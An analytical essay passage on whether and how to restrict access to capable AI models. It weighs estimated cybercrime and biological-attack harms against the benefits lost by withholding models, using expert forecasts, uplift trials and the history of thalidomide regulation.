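Anterola and colleagues use a published formula related to these. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They scale the result by how much the access conditions reduce exposure.

By one estimate, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure taken from Californian law, a trusted-access programme would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

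That target is demanding, but the estimates behind it are uncertain. They start from $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, a figure that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the effects of AI and of the access checks are the researchers' own assumptions. The $68 billion also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. The researchers show that about $18 billion would remain even if defensive AI cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, so their conclusion about unrestricted public access is better supported than the 1.5% figure.

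A larger problem is that the estimate uses a world without AI as its baseline. Attackers can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is comparable to Mythos 5, so restricting Mythos 5 prevents less damage than the estimate implies. The open release also provides a rough test, since damage should rise by tens of billions of dollars a year if the estimate is right. But a rise of that size could easily go undetected because the damage figures are uncertain by a factor of ten.

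*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) finds that AI increased the estimated risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, but advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

Expected deaths from biological attacks are harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues give no figure because sophisticated attacks of this kind have been so rare that nobody has observed the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. They treat the overall chance of success as the product of the chances at each stage an attacker must get through, including planning, obtaining materials, preparing the agent and releasing it. An AI model that doubled the chance at each of four stages would therefore multiply the overall chance by 16.

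The experiments have had mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI can bring people with little training to expert level or above on biology tasks done on a computer. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks relevant to making a virus. Of those with AI and the internet, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

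Those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. It also used models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that practical skill was still a barrier then, but weak evidence about the much newer models of late 2026.

Without a record of attacks to study, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. Both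 figures are minimums, since an epidemic could kill far more.

In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the forecast risk was 1.25%. Safeguards reduced it to 0.4%, which would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. But the safeguards included closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders, so the forecast doesn't show what verifying users would achieve by itself. It also assumes there are no open-weight substitutes, which weaken controls on access.

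### The cost of withholding

A company that refuses to supply a dangerous product also causes harm, or at least allows it. Nancy Paller told the 1997 workshop that thalidomide had given her son, who had AIDS, a quality of life in his last year that other AIDS drugs could not. The New York Review of Books reports that AIDS patients replied to the survivors that the real danger was withholding a possibly life-saving treatment from people who needed it. Its reviewer admitted that he would want the rules relaxed if a relative had resistant myeloma, but would ask why anyone had allowed the drug if his own child were born injured. He concluded that neither feeling was a good basis for national policy.

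The calculation should therefore include the benefit. Suppose that each of the 10,000 invented cyber users prevents $5,000 of damage a year, or $50 million in total. The company should then supply the model, because failures cause only $20 million of damage. But if a safer public model would let the same users prevent 90% of that damage anyway, the restricted model adds only $5 million of benefit, which doesn't justify $20 million of harm. Attackers' alternatives matter too, because supplying a tool is less dangerous if they can replace it with another.

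Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that overly tight access can also concentrate power over AI in a few organisations and delay safety research. These harms are harder to price, and they affect people the company may never hear from.

Some philosophers would object to adding up the two sides, because they think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, a company that arms an attacker does something worse than one that leaves a defender without help. This gives a company some reason for caution, but the reason is weaker when the company has built the dangerous capability itself and competitors are about to release the same capability.

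### Hazards missing from the calculation

The formula would have supported selling thalidomide in 1958. Distillers believed that each failure would cause almost no harm, so the estimated total would have been close to zero however many people took the drug. The 1998 programme repeated the mistake on a smaller scale by not including a check for blood clots.

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Most experts in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial, predicting that 27% would succeed with it. Before they learned the result, a quarter of them put the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. These estimates differ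 by at least 200 times, so someone using the formula could justify almost any policy by choosing among them.

A dangerous product may have unknown benefits as well as unknown harms. Nobody had shown in 1962 that thalidomide could treat cancer, although a doctor in Shropshire asked that year whether anyone was looking into it. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to supply a product or withhold it. It matters more whether the supplier can undo a mistake. Celgene could have stopped shipping thalidomide, and patients would soon have run out. Anthropic can switch off a hosted model in hours. Kembery and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a downloadable model once it has spread, and the same is true of a pathogen.

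In cybersecurity, this favours supplying a hosted model to a small group, watching what happens and expanding access gradually. The method works less well in biology, because a small trial is unlikely to reveal a very rare disaster and the first failure could be irreversible. SecureBio therefore wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports similar limits on the large biological datasets that developers will use to train future models, with stricter protection for riskier data. She says it is unresolved whether limiting data about human pathogens would be enough or whether the limits would have to cover much more of biology.
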